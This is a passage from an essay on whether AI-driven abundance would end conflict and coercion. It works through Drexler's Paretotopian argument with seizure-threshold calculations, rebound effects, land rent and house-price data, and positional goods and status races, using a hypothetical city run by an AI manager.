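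The AI that raises output could also weaken the motive that, on Kandiyali's reading of Marx, makes people share willingly. On that reading, he says, it would be a loss if AI replaced human beings, because people would no longer be providing for one another's fulfilment. In the example city, the manager supplies nearly everything, so a resident who would happily spend her days making furniture for her neighbours may find that none of them needs any.

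Cohen preferred a different route to equality without coercion. According to Lizárraga, he hoped that people living in reasonable comfort would share because they believed in equality, even if it required a moderate sacrifice. They would also believe that force was justified in other societies where people refused to share. Nobody would be coerced while everyone shared, but the members would already have accepted a reason for using coercion if some of them stopped sharing.

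### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

Drexler's (2018) argument does not require people to become kinder. His London talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, starts from two parties dividing a fixed quantity of resources, so whatever one gains, the other loses. He published an article with the same title in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, in August 2024. The title refers to a Pareto improvement, economists' term for a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

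If total wealth grows by half, both parties can gain, but if one takes 90%, the other ends up much poorer than before. If total wealth grows 1,000-fold, even a party left with a tenth is far richer than before. Drexler argues that getting a reasonable share then matters much more to each party than getting a larger one. Trying to grab nearly everything also risks a conflict that could destroy the gains. He concludes that each party does best to aim for an outcome that looks at least reasonably fair to the others.

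To illustrate, he assumes logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of a person's resources is worth the same to them. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. This is a common way to represent the fact that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have many.

### What a seizure is worth

Drexler presents the argument in diagrams, but a numerical example can also illustrate it. Suppose the example city, before its expansion, is divided into a hill district and a harbour district that each hold half of its resources. Each expects half of the enlarged total, but the hill district considers seizing 90% of it. If the attempt fails, the fighting wipes out the growth and leaves the hill district with what it had before the expansion.

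Let a district's utility be the natural logarithm (ln) of its resources as a multiple of what it started with, so that the starting point counts as zero. If the total grows by a factor of G, a peaceful half is worth ln G. Since 90% is 1.8 times as much as 50%, a successful seizure is worth ln(1.8G). A seizure that succeeds with probability p therefore pays, on average, only if

p > ln G / ln(1.8G).

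With 1.5-fold growth, this is ln 1.5 / ln 2.7, or about 41%. With 1,000-fold growth, it is ln 1,000 / ln 1,800, or about 92%. The hill might easily convince itself that its chances of victory were better than 41%, but it would have to be nearly certain of winning to put them above 92%.

This supports Drexler, though he overstates his case in his talk when he says that the risk-adjusted gains from trying to grab everything are negative. They are positive for a party with a 95% chance of success. The argument also depends on someone being able to resist. If residents had no means of fighting back, the risk of failure would hardly deter the manager, or whoever controlled it, from taking 90% of the city's wealth.

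Winning is just as attractive after 1,000-fold growth as after 1.5-fold growth, because the difference in utility between a 90% share and a 50% share is ln 1.8, or about 0.59, in both cases. But the utility the hill loses by failing rises from 0.41 to 6.91. The result therefore depends on the assumption that a failed seizure destroys the growth.

Suppose instead that fighting destroys nothing, and that the harbour takes 90% if the hill's seizure fails. The seizure is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above about 73% (ln 5 / ln 9). This threshold doesn't depend on G, so abundance makes no difference. A coup that captured an automated economy intact might be closer to this case than to Drexler's, since robots and power stations could keep working for whoever won.

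Larger growth also gives the harbour more reason to accept an unequal split. Suppose the hill demands 90%, and refusing leads either to an even split or to both districts keeping only what they started with. With 1.5-fold growth, the harbour should refuse however bad its chances are, because a tenth of the new total is less than a third of what it already has. With 1,000-fold growth, a tenth makes it 200 times richer, so it should refuse only if its chance of getting an even split is above about 77% (ln 200 / ln 1,000).

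Plenty therefore makes people less willing to fight, whether for a fair share or an excessive one. Violence may fall, but partly because the weaker party could be giving in. If the hill expects the harbour to give in, it has more reason to make the threat.

### Why the starting point matters

In a footnote to *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler acknowledges that logarithmic utility does not capture everything he needs. He imagines someone with an income of $100,000 a year who chooses either between $100,000 and $200,000 or between $100 million and $200 million. Logarithmic utility treats the two differences as equal, but Drexler thinks most people would be far more eager to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall. This seems right, although he offers no data.

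He infers that how much an outcome matters to people depends on their position when they consider it. To someone with $100,000, the gap between half and 90% of a vast fortune looks small. His argument therefore requires people to make, in effect, a single decision about the whole expansion before it happens. He says a series of small decisions would be different.

Drexler puts the usual growth of the world economy at around 3.5% a year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold expansion takes about 200 years. Suppose the hill decides each year whether to seize 90%, and risks only that year's growth if it fails. By the same calculation, a seizure is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above about 6%. The economy still ends up 1,000 times larger if peace holds, but the hill never has the whole expansion at stake in a single decision.

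People also get used to their new wealth after the expansion. A resident who has always lived on $100 million a year may want to double it as badly as her great-grandmother wanted to double $100,000. The two districts could agree on an even split in advance, while the gains still seem large to both. But if the hill residents' grandchildren would rather break the agreement, someone has to persuade or force them to keep it.

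### Other assumptions about what people want

The table gives the lowest chance of success at which trying to seize 90% is worthwhile under several alternatives to logarithmic utility. As in the first calculation, a district that fails returns to its starting point.

| What the district cares about | 1.5-fold growth | 1,000-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Resources, with every unit worth the same | 29% | 56% |
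| Resources, with logarithmic utility | 41% | 92% |
| The same, but with no value in having more than 100 times its starting holdings | 41% | Never pays |
| Only its share of the total | Any chance pays | Any chance pays |

Drexler points out that his argument is stronger if people's wants can be fully satisfied. Someone who wants good health, a warm house and plenty of time to fish gains nothing from a second fortune. He adds that information and other non-rivalrous goods, which many people can use at once, are becoming more important. If the hill wants a cure or a film that the harbour already has, it can have a copy, and the harbour loses nothing.

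But some people's aims have no limit. A movement that wants to build as many temples as possible may value the millionth temple as much as the first. The threshold for such a movement is 56% even after 1,000-fold growth, and further growth would not raise it, because the ratio approaches 1/1.8. Something similar could be true of ordinary consumers if Hume was right to call the desire for possessions insatiable, though he did not say how quickly the value of each additional possession falls.

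If the hill district cares only about its share of the total, growth does not reduce its temptation to seize more. It has 50% before the expansion and would have 50% after it. A failed seizure that returns both districts to their starting points would also leave it with 50%, so it has nothing to lose by trying. Real people presumably care both about what they have and about how it compares with what others have, so growth would reduce their temptation without removing it.

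### Rank and power over others

Drexler admits that concern for status can limit his argument. He replies that growth could make everyone richer without changing their rank. Billionaires would remain on top and build starships, while the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy a billionaire who wants to stay ahead, but it offers less to someone who is tired of being at the bottom, since nobody can move up unless somebody else moves down. Drexler claims only that a vast increase in resources can reduce the problem "to some degree".

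He regards the desire for power over others as a harder problem. He says in the talk that we object to other people having great resources and security because they tend to use them at our expense. The calculation counts a district's resources only as a benefit to their owners, but the hill could spend its 90% on weapons and use them to take the last tenth. If the harbour believes that the hill will seize everything next year, it has a reason to strike first out of fear, even if it would be content with half.

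Drexler answers that purely defensive systems could become good enough that one party's wealth would not threaten another's safety. He says this is central to his hopes and needs more investigation. Even if he is right, better defence would not satisfy someone who wants other people to obey him. That person would get what he wants only if they obeyed, so there is no larger total for them all to divide.

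In the article, Drexler suggests that competition for resources underlies many disputes over religion, ethnicity and grievance, but he does not claim that it is the only source of conflict. He suggests that these disputes have since become considerably independent of it, and he expects the effects of resource competition to persist indefinitely even if the competition itself vanished.

### Better off than before

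Whether a decision by the example city's manager makes someone lose depends on what that person would have had if the manager had decided differently. Drexler's argument is easy to misuse by comparing the decision only with the past. Everyone in the city is vastly richer than people are today, but that does not show that the manager never makes anyone lose. The widow whom the manager moves out of her lake house may be 1,000 times richer than her grandmother was, but she has still lost her house.

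The expansion leaves the number of lakeside homes at 10,000, so for a dispute over them G is 1 and ln G is zero. A resident who tries to force his way into one, and at worst ends up back in his old flat, should try it however poor his chances are. He would reconsider if he also risked losing his share of everything else the city produces. But that requires someone to threaten to take his share away. If he is entitled to it, the threat is coercion, and the 1,000-fold rise in output would make it very effective.

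## How to tell a cheap good from an abundant one, with land as the test case

When people clash over something scarce, the next step is to check whether AI has made it abundant. Price alone, which is what most people look at, isn't enough to tell, because what society spends on a good is its price times the quantity people use, and the quantity can grow. If robots can bake a loaf for a thousandth of the old cost, probably nobody will have to go without bread. But if computing becomes 1,000 times cheaper and people use 1,000 times as much of it, it takes up as much of society's resources as before, and someone still has to decide whose project runs first.

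Land raises a different difficulty because it is a fixed stock, meaning the amount in a given place does not grow with output. Robots may build houses for almost nothing, but the lakeshore in the example city stays the same length. When everything else gets cheaper, people may have more money left to bid for land there.

### Rebound

Economists call the extra demand that follows a fall in cost "rebound". Fouquet and Pearson (2012) explain in *The Long Run Demand for Lighting* that a 20% rebound means a more efficient technology saves only 80% of the energy it would if people's habits stayed the same. If people end up using more energy than before, economists call it "backfire". The economist William Stanley Jevons expected this for coal in 1865, arguing that better engines would "only accelerate anew the consumption of coal".

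The size of the rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which people increase their use of a good when its price falls by 1%. As the good gets cheaper, total spending on it falls if the elasticity is below one, stays the same if it is exactly one, and rises if it is above one.

The real price of artificial light in Britain fell 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while total use rose 40,000-fold, so Britain spent about 13 times as much on light in 2000 as in 1800. Population growth and rising incomes account for some of this increase. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the price elasticity of demand reached 1.7 in the late nineteenth century, then fell rapidly in the twentieth. They also cite a review that put the rebound in household lighting at 5–20%, and a study that put it at 50–200% among poor rural households in India.

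A plausible explanation is that people want much more light when they spend their evenings in the dark than when they have a lamp in every room. Rebound can therefore delay abundance for a century without preventing it. The British economy grew by much more than 13-fold between 1800 and 2000, so spending on light was a smaller share of it by the end, even though people were using light lavishly.

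It is too early to know whether AI will follow the same path. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand for large language models is just above one. They infer limited scope for the kind of backfire Jevons described. Even at an elasticity of one, however, falling prices do not reduce total spending. In a later article with the same main title, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis put the fall in the price of intelligence at roughly a thousandfold. If the elasticity stayed near one throughout such a fall, AI would become extremely cheap without becoming abundant. These estimates are preliminary, though, and the short-run elasticity may not hold for long.

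Some estimates for cloud computing are above one and others are below it. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) lists an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, later averages between about 0.63 and 0.94 for groups of rented machines, and another estimate of about 0.5. None covers computing in general.

### Where the savings go

If rebound is weak and spending on automated goods falls, people may use what they save to compete for things nobody can make more of. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, preprint, September 2026) calculates how much of the saving ends up as rent on a fixed stock.

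In this model, people value automated goods, land, and a basic resource that they can either consume directly or turn into automated goods. Their preferences for land and the resource are logarithmic, like the utility in Drexler's argument. Let β be the weight people put on land and γ the weight they put on the resource left after paying for automated goods. Each person uses s units of land at a rent of p per unit and consumes z units of the remaining resource.

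1. Spending a little more on land is worth β/(ps) per unit spent. Spending a little more on the remaining resource is worth γ/z.
2. A person who has divided their budget well cannot gain by shifting spending from one to the other, so the two values are equal, and ps = (β/γ)z.
3. Adding this up over everyone, total land rent is β/γ times the total amount of the remaining resource.
4. If society has M of the resource and puts qX of it into automated goods, where q is the cost of each good and X the quantity, then M − qX remains.

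Therefore:

total rent = (β/γ)(M − qX)

To put numbers on this, suppose each person has 10 units of the resource and one unit of land, and that β and γ are equal. If people spend 5 on automated goods, 5 remains and land rent is 5. If spending on automated goods falls to 1, land rent rises to 9. If demand rebounds fully, so that spending stays at 5, rent stays at 5 however cheap the goods become. (Spending adds up to more than 10 because rent is also income for the people who own the land.)

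The effect is larger when measured in loaves. Suppose the price of a loaf falls from 1 unit to a thousandth of a unit. A resident who used to buy 5 loaves with 5 units now buys 1,000 loaves with 1 unit. Meanwhile, the rent on a plot of land has risen from the price of 5 loaves to the price of 9,000. Someone whose only wealth was a large store of bread would be much further from affording a house than before.

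In the same example, rent can never exceed 10, because people cannot save more on automated goods than they were spending on them. So a 1,000-fold rise in output does not raise land rent 1,000-fold. Rent may even fall. If lower prices led people to spend 8 units on automated goods, rent would drop to 2.

Whether land rent rises or falls depends on how quickly people get their fill of automated goods. If doubling the amount of these goods cuts the value of the next one by more than half, people spend less on them in total and land rent rises. If it cuts the value by less than half, people spend more on them and land rent falls. Song defines an automated good as abundant when total spending on it approaches zero as productivity rises, which is close to the definition used here. By that definition, when automated goods become abundant, people put more of their resources into bidding for land.

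The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its numbers come from simulations of the model rather than from data. According to its statement on AI use, the human authors must still complete a final manual check of all the proofs. The derivation of the identity above is complete, so readers can check it, but they may doubt its assumptions. The model assumes that preferences are logarithmic, that everyone has the same β and γ, and that competition keeps the price of automated goods at cost. If a monopolist kept the price of bread high, spending on bread might not fall even when baking cost nothing.

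In Song's model, it also matters who owns the land. When β and γ are equal, a resident who owns no land but has an average share of everything else uses half the average amount of land. Cheaper bread does not change that fraction, because the landowners she bids against have cheaper bread too.

### Trammell's Mongolian

The economist Philip Trammell doubts that spending on automated goods will shrink as this story requires. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he imagined a Mongolian of the distant past, who knows about horses, yogurt, yurts and singers, predicting what a much richer society would buy. He might wrongly conclude that because people can use only so many horses and yurts, they will spend nearly everything on singers, whom nobody can mass-produce, once the other goods become cheap. People instead invented new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share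 of spending. Trammell expects automation to keep producing new kinds of goods that people will spend money on, "though it could go either way".

His example concerns human performers, but the reasoning applies equally to land. In terms of Song's identity, new goods would keep qX from falling, so nothing would push land rent up. Patel's current example of new uses raising a good's value is the H100, an Nvidia chip for running AI. It costs more to rent than it did three years earlier, although better chips have since appeared, because smarter models make each hour of computing more valuable.

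If Trammell is right, the price of a lakeside home may not rise much. This would help a resident who wants to buy one when other buyers would rather spend their money on products that do not exist yet. But those products would end the conflict over the homes only if 190,000 of the 200,000 people who want one lost interest.

### What happened to land prices

Economists can test whether growth pushes up land prices because rich countries have long records of house prices. In *No Price Like Home*, Knoll, Schularick and Steger (2017) assembled house prices for 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices hardly rose until the mid-twentieth century, then climbed steeply.

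The price of a house covers the building and the land under it. Records of land prices are rare, so Knoll and colleagues inferred them from the difference between house prices and construction costs. Between 1950 and 2012, house prices rose by a factor of 3.3, construction costs by a factor of 1.5, and land prices by a factor of 7.5. If land makes up half the value of a house, the rise in land prices accounts for 84% of the increase in house prices. That share is 76% if land makes up a quarter of the value, and 92% if it makes up three quarters. Among individual countries, the share ranged from 73% in Britain to 96% in Finland.

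The rise in land prices after 1950 counts against applying Trammell's Mongolian example to land. Television, air travel and computers arrived or spread over the next six decades, and people spent heavily on them, yet the price of land rose more than sevenfold. But land prices did not rise between 1870 and 1950, even though income and population grew substantially then too. Perhaps railways, trams and cars brought more land within reach by letting people live further from their work. Since growth does not always make land more expensive, it would be rash to extend the trend since 1950 to an economy 1,000 times larger.

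More recent figures from Australia show the same pattern as the postwar decades. *Rising land costs cripple housing affordability* (van Onselen, 2026) reports that residential land was worth 1.1 times the country's annual output in 1989 and 3.0 times in 2024–25. Land made up 75% of the value of Australian housing, up from 54% in 1990–91. *Australia's residential land bubble swells* (MacroBusiness, 2025) reports that the value of the buildings hardly changed relative to output, rising from 0.88 times to 1.0 times. If robots could put up buildings in Australia for nothing and land prices stayed the same, the cost of housing would fall by only a quarter.

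Australia has an enormous amount of land, most of it nearly empty, but buyers are bidding up the price of land near jobs and other people, with permission to build on it. Geography causes some of the shortage of such land, and the law may cause some too, so a government could relieve part of it by changing the law, without AI.

Economists disagree about how far technology could help. In *Das House Kapital*, Grossmann, Larin and Steger (2025) attribute part of the long-run rise in house prices to slow technological progress in construction. Robot builders might end that part of the rise. In *The Increasing Income Elasticity of Housing Prices*, Oikarinen, Bourassa and Hoesli (2025) predict that as an economy grows, land will make up more of the price of housing, making housing prices respond more strongly to people's incomes. If they are right, construction costs will matter less and less.

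In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects that the very rich might bid up the world's most beautiful beach but would take no interest in a million ordinary houses around Kansas City, which is a reason not to treat all land alike. He notes that the price of a median American house buys over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. He estimates that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of world income, and he sees few signs that this share is rising. It might rise a great deal if people began to cover the earth with solar panels and robot factories, but he thinks that could be a long way off.

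The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with the Australian data. If residential land is worth three times annual output and yields even 3% of its value a year, it brings in 9% of output, before counting farms or mines. Housing is expensive in Australia, and Trammell attributes much of the value of urban homes to their nearness to other people rather than to the land itself. But that nearness is scarce too. In the example city, a lakefront plot is much more like Trammell's beach than his pasture.

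### The coercion that land calls forth

A dispute over land can lead to several kinds of coercion, and a 1,000-fold rise in output affects each of them differently.

The most basic use of coercion over land is to exclude people. An owner can have the police remove someone who moves into his spare bedroom. People seldom notice this coercion because most of them stay out without being asked, but they do so partly because the police would come. Abolishing private ownership would not remove the need for exclusion. If the city owned all the lakeside homes and assigned them by need, a family given one would still rely on somebody to keep the other applicants out. Turning away an applicant who has no claim to the house still takes force, or the threat of it, if he refuses to leave, although it is not a coercive trade-off.

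A zoning rule that allows only detached houses on the lake stops an owner from putting up a tower and keeps out the people who would have lived there. In this case the coercion causes some of the scarcity. Repealing the rule would free the owner and house more people, but his neighbours would lose their view without having agreed to it. Robots that could put up a tower in a weekend would probably make such disputes more common.

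Compulsory purchase lets the state take land, with payment, even if the owner doesn't want to sell. Governments use it for railways because otherwise a single owner on the route could demand an enormous price. Advanced technology may often make it unnecessary, for instance by making tunnels cheap enough to run the line underground. But where the state needs the surface, abundance makes it harder to compensate owners. The AI manager could offer a widow whose lake house is on the route any quantity of manufactured goods, but she already has as many as she wants. Money would make up for her loss only if it could buy her a similar house on the same lake, and she would have to persuade another owner to sell.

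A land tax charges owners according to what their land would be worth without any buildings on it. An owner who refuses to pay may eventually lose the land. Trammell points out that taxing land does not reduce its supply and that landlords cannot move it abroad, whereas taxes on machines and other capital slow growth and drive investment away. But a land tax is limited by what the land can earn. If an acre can earn only $1,000 a year, nobody will want to own it when the tax is $1,100. Because natural resources earn about 5% of income, he concludes that taxing them cannot be enough to limit inequality.

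Who bears the cost of a land tax is also less certain than economists used to think. In the standard theory, a new land tax reduces the price of land by the full value of all future tax payments, so whoever owns the land when the tax begins bears the whole burden. In *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation* (2024), Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding studied differences in land tax rates between Danish municipalities and found no effect on home prices, precisely enough to rule out the standard prediction. If this holds elsewhere, later buyers would share the burden, since they would pay the same price as before plus the tax.

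A land tax can nevertheless help a resident who owns no land afford more of it, which cheaper bread cannot do. In Song's model, if the manager taxed away all land rent and paid it out equally, she would have the same spending power as if she owned an equal share of the land, and she could afford an average amount instead of half the average. The manager would be coercing the people who paid the tax, and the number of plots would not change.

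### Building higher

The quickest way to supply more homes is to put more of them on the same land. Song's preprint describes a parallel case with computer chips. If better technology lets a fixed set of chips do ever more work, their rent can fall towards zero without anyone making more chips, but if the chips strictly limit how much work can get done, the rent persists. Farmland resembles the first case when yields rise, and so does housing land if people are happy to live in towers.

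In the example city, building 20 flats on each of the 10,000 plots would provide 200,000 homes, one for each resident who wants to live there. But some residents may want a house with a garden on quiet water, and a fourteenth-floor flat above a crowded beach is a different good. The current occupants would also have to give up their houses before anyone could build, and some would do so only under compulsory purchase.

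The city could put the towers behind the existing houses instead, or have its robots dig a second lake. Either would satisfy some of the people waiting, at little cost. To find out how many, the city could ask them whether they would give up their claim to one of the original homes in exchange for a new one. A planner who only counts housing units will overestimate how much of the conflict the new homes have resolved.

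### Virtual places

Everyone can have a virtual lake, because copies cost almost nothing. Each resident can have the best view without keeping anybody else out. For someone who mainly wants to look at the water, a good enough simulation might be as valuable as a real lake. It would then meet Hume's condition for property rules to become useless.

Virtual places might reduce demand for ordinary city land even more. If Trammell is right that much of the value of an urban home comes from being near other people, technology that made distant people seem to be in the same room would reduce the number who need to live close together. Video calls already allow some office workers to live far from their colleagues. People using such technology would still need somewhere to live, but they could choose places with plenty of land, such as Montana.

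A virtual lake view would not help someone who wants to swim in the lake where she learned to swim, or who wants the house because her parents died there. Nor would it satisfy someone who wants the view for prestige, since a view that everybody has confers none. An AI manager could easily overlook these differences. Residents may report the same pleasure from the virtual view as from the real one, and the AI may conclude that a resident it has moved from one to the other has lost nothing. Whether the substitute is as good depends on what the resident wanted, which may have been the lake itself rather than the pleasure of seeing it.

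### Space

Settling space would provide far more land than people could create by digging or building on earth. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* discusses *Deep Utopia*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a "post-scarcity" world where machines do all economically valuable work at almost no cost. The article points out that physical resources, especially land, would still limit such an economy, and that space exploration could hugely increase the room for building but not make it infinite. The article adds that if people developed very powerful AI but did not settle space, housing might absorb much of their wealth, as it does in rich countries now.

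Distance is a bigger problem than finite room, which could be ample for any population we can foresee. Hardly any of the people who cannot afford a house in Sydney buy cheap pasture in Montana instead. If they turn down that land because it is far from their friends and work, they are unlikely to prefer Mars, which is much farther away and has no breathable air.

Space could still ease the pressure on land indirectly. Trammell mentions that productive capital might move there, although his concern is that its owners would escape taxation. If solar panels and robot factories went into orbit, they would not compete with homes for land on earth. This would reduce the distant risk that industry covers the planet, but it would not lengthen the shore of the lake.

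### The lakeside homes

Applying the step to the example city starts with what the residents say they want. If they want shelter, the manager can provide it for everyone with a negligible share of the city's resources, so shelter is abundant and no reason remains to coerce anyone over it. If they want to live on this particular lake, setting the price of the homes there at zero would make them cheap without adding any, and it might draw more people into the queue.

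The usual mistake is to describe a good without mentioning what people are competing for. "Housing will cost almost nothing" may be true of walls and roofs while the land underneath costs more than ever. The mistake is easy to recognise because the speaker quotes the cost of producing something whose value depends mostly on its location.

Suppose the manager offers substitutes to all 200,000 people who want one of the 10,000 homes on the lake. In this invented case, 110,000 are content with a flat in a tower behind the shore or a house on a newly dug lake, and another 50,000 are content with a virtual view. The other 40,000 will accept only one of the original homes. Abundance has cut the number who go without what they want from 190,000 to 30,000, without anyone being forced into a substitute. A lottery or an auction might decide who gets the original homes, but the winners would still need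 the others to stay out.

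## Status and goods whose value depends on rank

Some of the 40,000 residents who turn down every substitute for a house on the lake may want one because most people can't have one. A second lake would not help them, and building more houses on the first would make a house there less valuable to them. The fourth step is therefore to ask whether people want the thing itself or a place above others. A positional good is one whose value to its holder depends on how the holder ranks against others. The simplest example is first place in a race, which can't be given to everyone.

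### Keynes's two classes of needs

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of abundance in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high, and suggested that a fifteen-hour week would be enough work for most people. He divided human needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only if meeting those needs lifts them above their neighbours. He thought people could soon satisfy their absolute needs and would then prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer, but that relative needs might be insatiable, "for the higher the general level, the higher still are they".

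Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared Keynes's forecast of a 15-hour week with what happened in Britain. By 2011 output per person was a little over five times its 1931 level, so growth was on course to meet his forecast. Men's working time, averaged over the year, had fallen from about 48 hours a week to about 35, still far above 15. The forecast looks better over a whole life, since a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58% more hours of leisure and housework than one in 1931, mostly because of a much longer retirement.

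Crafts lists keeping up with the neighbours as one of several explanations for the missing leisure. Others are that higher wages make an hour off more expensive, new products create new wants, and people have to save for long retirements. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* instead blames distribution, because the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. The forecast's failure is compatible with a strong desire for rank, but we can't infer from it how strong that desire is.

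### Hirsch's positional economy and Frank's spending races

Fred Hirsch, another economist, coined the term "positional goods" and made them central to *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He contrasted the material economy, whose output can grow for everyone, with a positional economy of things that are scarce by nature or by social arrangement, or that get worse as more people use them. If everybody gets a degree that impresses employers, for example, employers ask for a higher one, and everybody studies longer to compete for the same jobs. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. He thought growth makes such competition fiercer, because people who have enough material goods turn to positional ones.

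Hirsch's category is wider than the definition used here because it includes goods like a quiet stretch of shore, which its owner may love without caring who else has one. A second lake may satisfy people who miss out on the shore, but no manufactured good can substitute for ranking above other people.

*Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) explains how the desire for position can make everyone worse off. Frank asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people, he says, choose the smaller house. But most also choose four weeks of holiday where others get six over two weeks where others get one. He infers that the value of a house depends more on what others have than the value of a holiday does.

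Frank's argument depends on people caring more about how their houses compare with their neighbours' than about how their holidays compare. If they cared equally about both, someone who worked extra hours to buy a bigger house would gain rank in housing but lose it in leisure, so there would be no reason to overwork. Because houses count for more, each household has a reason to give up leisure for a bigger one. When they all do so, the ranking stays the same and everyone has less leisure. Frank compares this to an arms race between two countries, which makes both poorer without making either safer.

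He also says that when the richest people build larger houses, those just below them revise their idea of an acceptable house, and so on down the scale. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, more than twice the increase that he says traditional theories predict. This fits his account, but mortgages and building methods also changed over that period.

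### A status game

A simple game shows how falling costs affect such a race. Two neighbours, Ada and Ben, both want the higher status, which is worth 10 to whoever has it. If they tie, each gets 5. Competing, by building a bigger house or throwing a grander party, costs 3.

| | Ben holds back | Ben competes |
|---|---|---|
| Ada holds back | 5 each | Ada 0, Ben 7 |
| Ada competes | Ada 7, Ben 0 | 2 each |

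Ada does better by competing whether Ben holds back (7 rather than 5) or competes (2 rather than 0). The same is true of Ben, so they both compete and get 2 each, although they would have had 5 each if both had held back.

Now suppose Ada and Ben each have to spend 1,000 times less to compete, only 0.003. They both still compete, but each ends up with 4.997. Abundance has almost eliminated the waste, but it hasn't reduced the conflict. If Ada gets ahead from a tie, she still gains 5 and Ben still loses 5, because there are only 10 units of status to divide.

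A fall in cost can also start a race. If first place is worth 10, a tie 5 and last place 0, two rivals would not compete at a cost of 6, because moving up one step gains only 5. If the cost fell to 3, both would compete and still tie, leaving each with 2 instead of 5. The cost would have to fall further for them to recover most of that loss.

The losses from competing for status may not stay small. Once anybody can have a palace, owning one no longer puts Ada ahead of Ben, and if she wants to be ahead she has to find something he cannot easily match. She might spend ten years learning the violin, or climb without a rope. Robots reduce neither the years of practice nor the danger of a fall. If each of them loses 3 in time or danger to the new contest, they are back to 2 each, even though the city has 1,000 times the output.

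Two people competing for rank would both gain from a rule against competing, but each would do better still by breaking it while the other complied, so someone would have to enforce it. In that respect it resembles the law against Sunday work that Mill considered, rather than the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

People can also gain rank by making others do worse. *Competitive Preferences and Status as an Incentive* describes an experiment in which participants did a task for a flat wage that didn't depend on their rank. They worked harder when they learned how they ranked, and some paid to sabotage other people's output. Residents who can replace any possession have little to fear from theft, but they may still need protection from people who would sabotage them to gain rank.

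### What people choose when asked

Researchers usually measure how much people value status by asking them to choose between hypothetical worlds. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) gave such choices to 257 students, faculty and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health. Respondents could earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000, or earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both worlds. About half chose the first world, where they had half the income but earned more than others. Rank mattered most for attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least for holidays.

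People at a school of public health are not representative of the general population. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany to choose between receiving €3,000 a month while others got €2,000 and receiving €4,000 while others got €6,000. Respondents could also say they had no preference. The smaller income with the higher rank was chosen by 32.8%, and 25.3% chose rank over amount for leisure. Their own child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose rank than the larger amount. People who said they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose rank, which suggests that the question measures roughly what it is meant to.

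Respondents who were satisfied with their income were somewhat more likely to choose rank, though the link was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. If it holds up, getting richer may make people care more about their position. The survey also found only a modest difference between concern for rank in income and in leisure, and Frank's race depends on that difference. Other surveys have produced mixed results. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, quotes a Swedish study that found income and cars highly positional but not leisure, and another study that found considerable concern for position even in holidays and insurance.

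Hypothetical choices have no real consequences, so people may answer in ways that make them look nice. Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, tested this with 4,934 Americans. Each scenario specified the respondent's income, the national average income, and what other people believed the respondent earned. Some participants said which scenario they preferred. Others predicted which scenario most participants would choose and earned a bonus if they were right.

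The two methods gave opposite results on whether people want to look richer. Participants who stated their own preference chose, on average, to look poorer than they were. In the version with the bonus, choices implied that people would give up 0.259% of their income to look 1% richer, and 0.164% to make the average person 1% poorer. For someone with an income of $50,000, those amounts are about $130 and $82, respectively. Bottan and colleagues estimated that being richer than others matters in itself at most 19.3% as much as being seen as richer.

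They think that the bonus reduces the pressure to appear modest. But guessing what other people want is not the same as revealing what you want, and they cite earlier research in which most people rated their own concern for status as minor compared with everyone else's. We can't determine from the bonus whether people are honest about others and dishonest about themselves, or too cynical about others.

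Experiments with real money or goods avoid part of this problem. Brown and Cason (2025), in *Local inequality and own rank preferences*, gave 192 American students unequal earnings in groups of eight and let each move money from one group member to another. Students could not change their own earnings, but in half the rounds they could change their rank. Most transfers moved money from the top of the group to the bottom, and the desire for rank was weak overall. It was stronger after students had played a game of pure chance in pairs for a dollar, especially among the losers. The students knew nothing about one another except their earnings, so if people mostly want others to see them as rich, they had little to gain from a higher rank in this experiment.

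Behaviour seems to change when goods are visible. In *See it to believe it*, Alves, Leites and Salas let 20-year-olds in Uruguay choose between a good that other people would see and one that they would not, after a friend had received one of the two. The choices shifted only when the friend had received the visible good. *Conspicuous Consumption in the United States and China* fits a model to data from both countries and estimates that Chinese consumers care 20% more than Americans about what their peers believe.

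Many people would pay something for rank, but how much depends heavily on who is asking, who is watching, and whether they have just lost a game. This variation gives some reason to think the desire for rank can be weakened, but not that material abundance would weaken it.

### Taxing the race

Frank's remedy is a tax on spending. Each household would subtract its savings from its income and pay tax on the remainder, at rates that rise steeply with the amount. A family deciding whether to add a third storey would face a higher price, and so would the neighbours it was trying to outdo. Frank compares the tax to charging factories for what they discharge into a river, and says it no more endorses envy than that charge endorses pollution.

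In the game, a tax of more than 2 on competing is enough to deter it. Competing already costs 3, so the tax brings the total cost above the 5 gained by getting ahead. Ada and Ben both hold back, nobody pays the tax, and each has 5 instead of 2.

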